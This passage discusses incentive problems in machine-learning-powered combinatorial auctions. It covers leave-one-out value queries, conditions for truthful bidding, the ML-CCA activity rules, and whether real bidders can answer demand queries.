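Brero, Lubin and Seuken's remedy is to ask about the best allocations with one bidder left out, so that this bidder's model doesn't affect which questions are asked. About three quarters of the value queries are chosen this way. Truthful answers are then an ex post equilibrium if a bidder's answers don't affect the surplus found when that bidder is left out, and if the auction finds an efficient allocation when everyone is truthful. According to Soumalias and colleagues, the hybrid auction nearly meets the second condition in three of their markets.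 In the Canadian one, it still loses almost 5 per cent of the surplus.

The 2023 ML-CCA paper treats incentives as a separate problem and proposes using the activity and payment rules of existing clock auctions. One such activity rule requires only that a bidder's choices be consistent with each other, so it works even when prices fall. Training a model on a bidder's answers can also expose answers that no valuation could explain, but a bidder who consistently imitates a weaker rival would go undetected.

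Simulated bidders also find their best bundle exactly at any prices, which a telecommunications company may not be able to do. *Prices, Bids, Values* responds that real bidders can often see that a licence is overpriced without knowing precisely what it is worth, so a demand query may be easier for them than its mathematics suggests. The paper bases this partly on conversations with practitioners and acknowledges that little formal research exists on how hard bidders find each kind of question.
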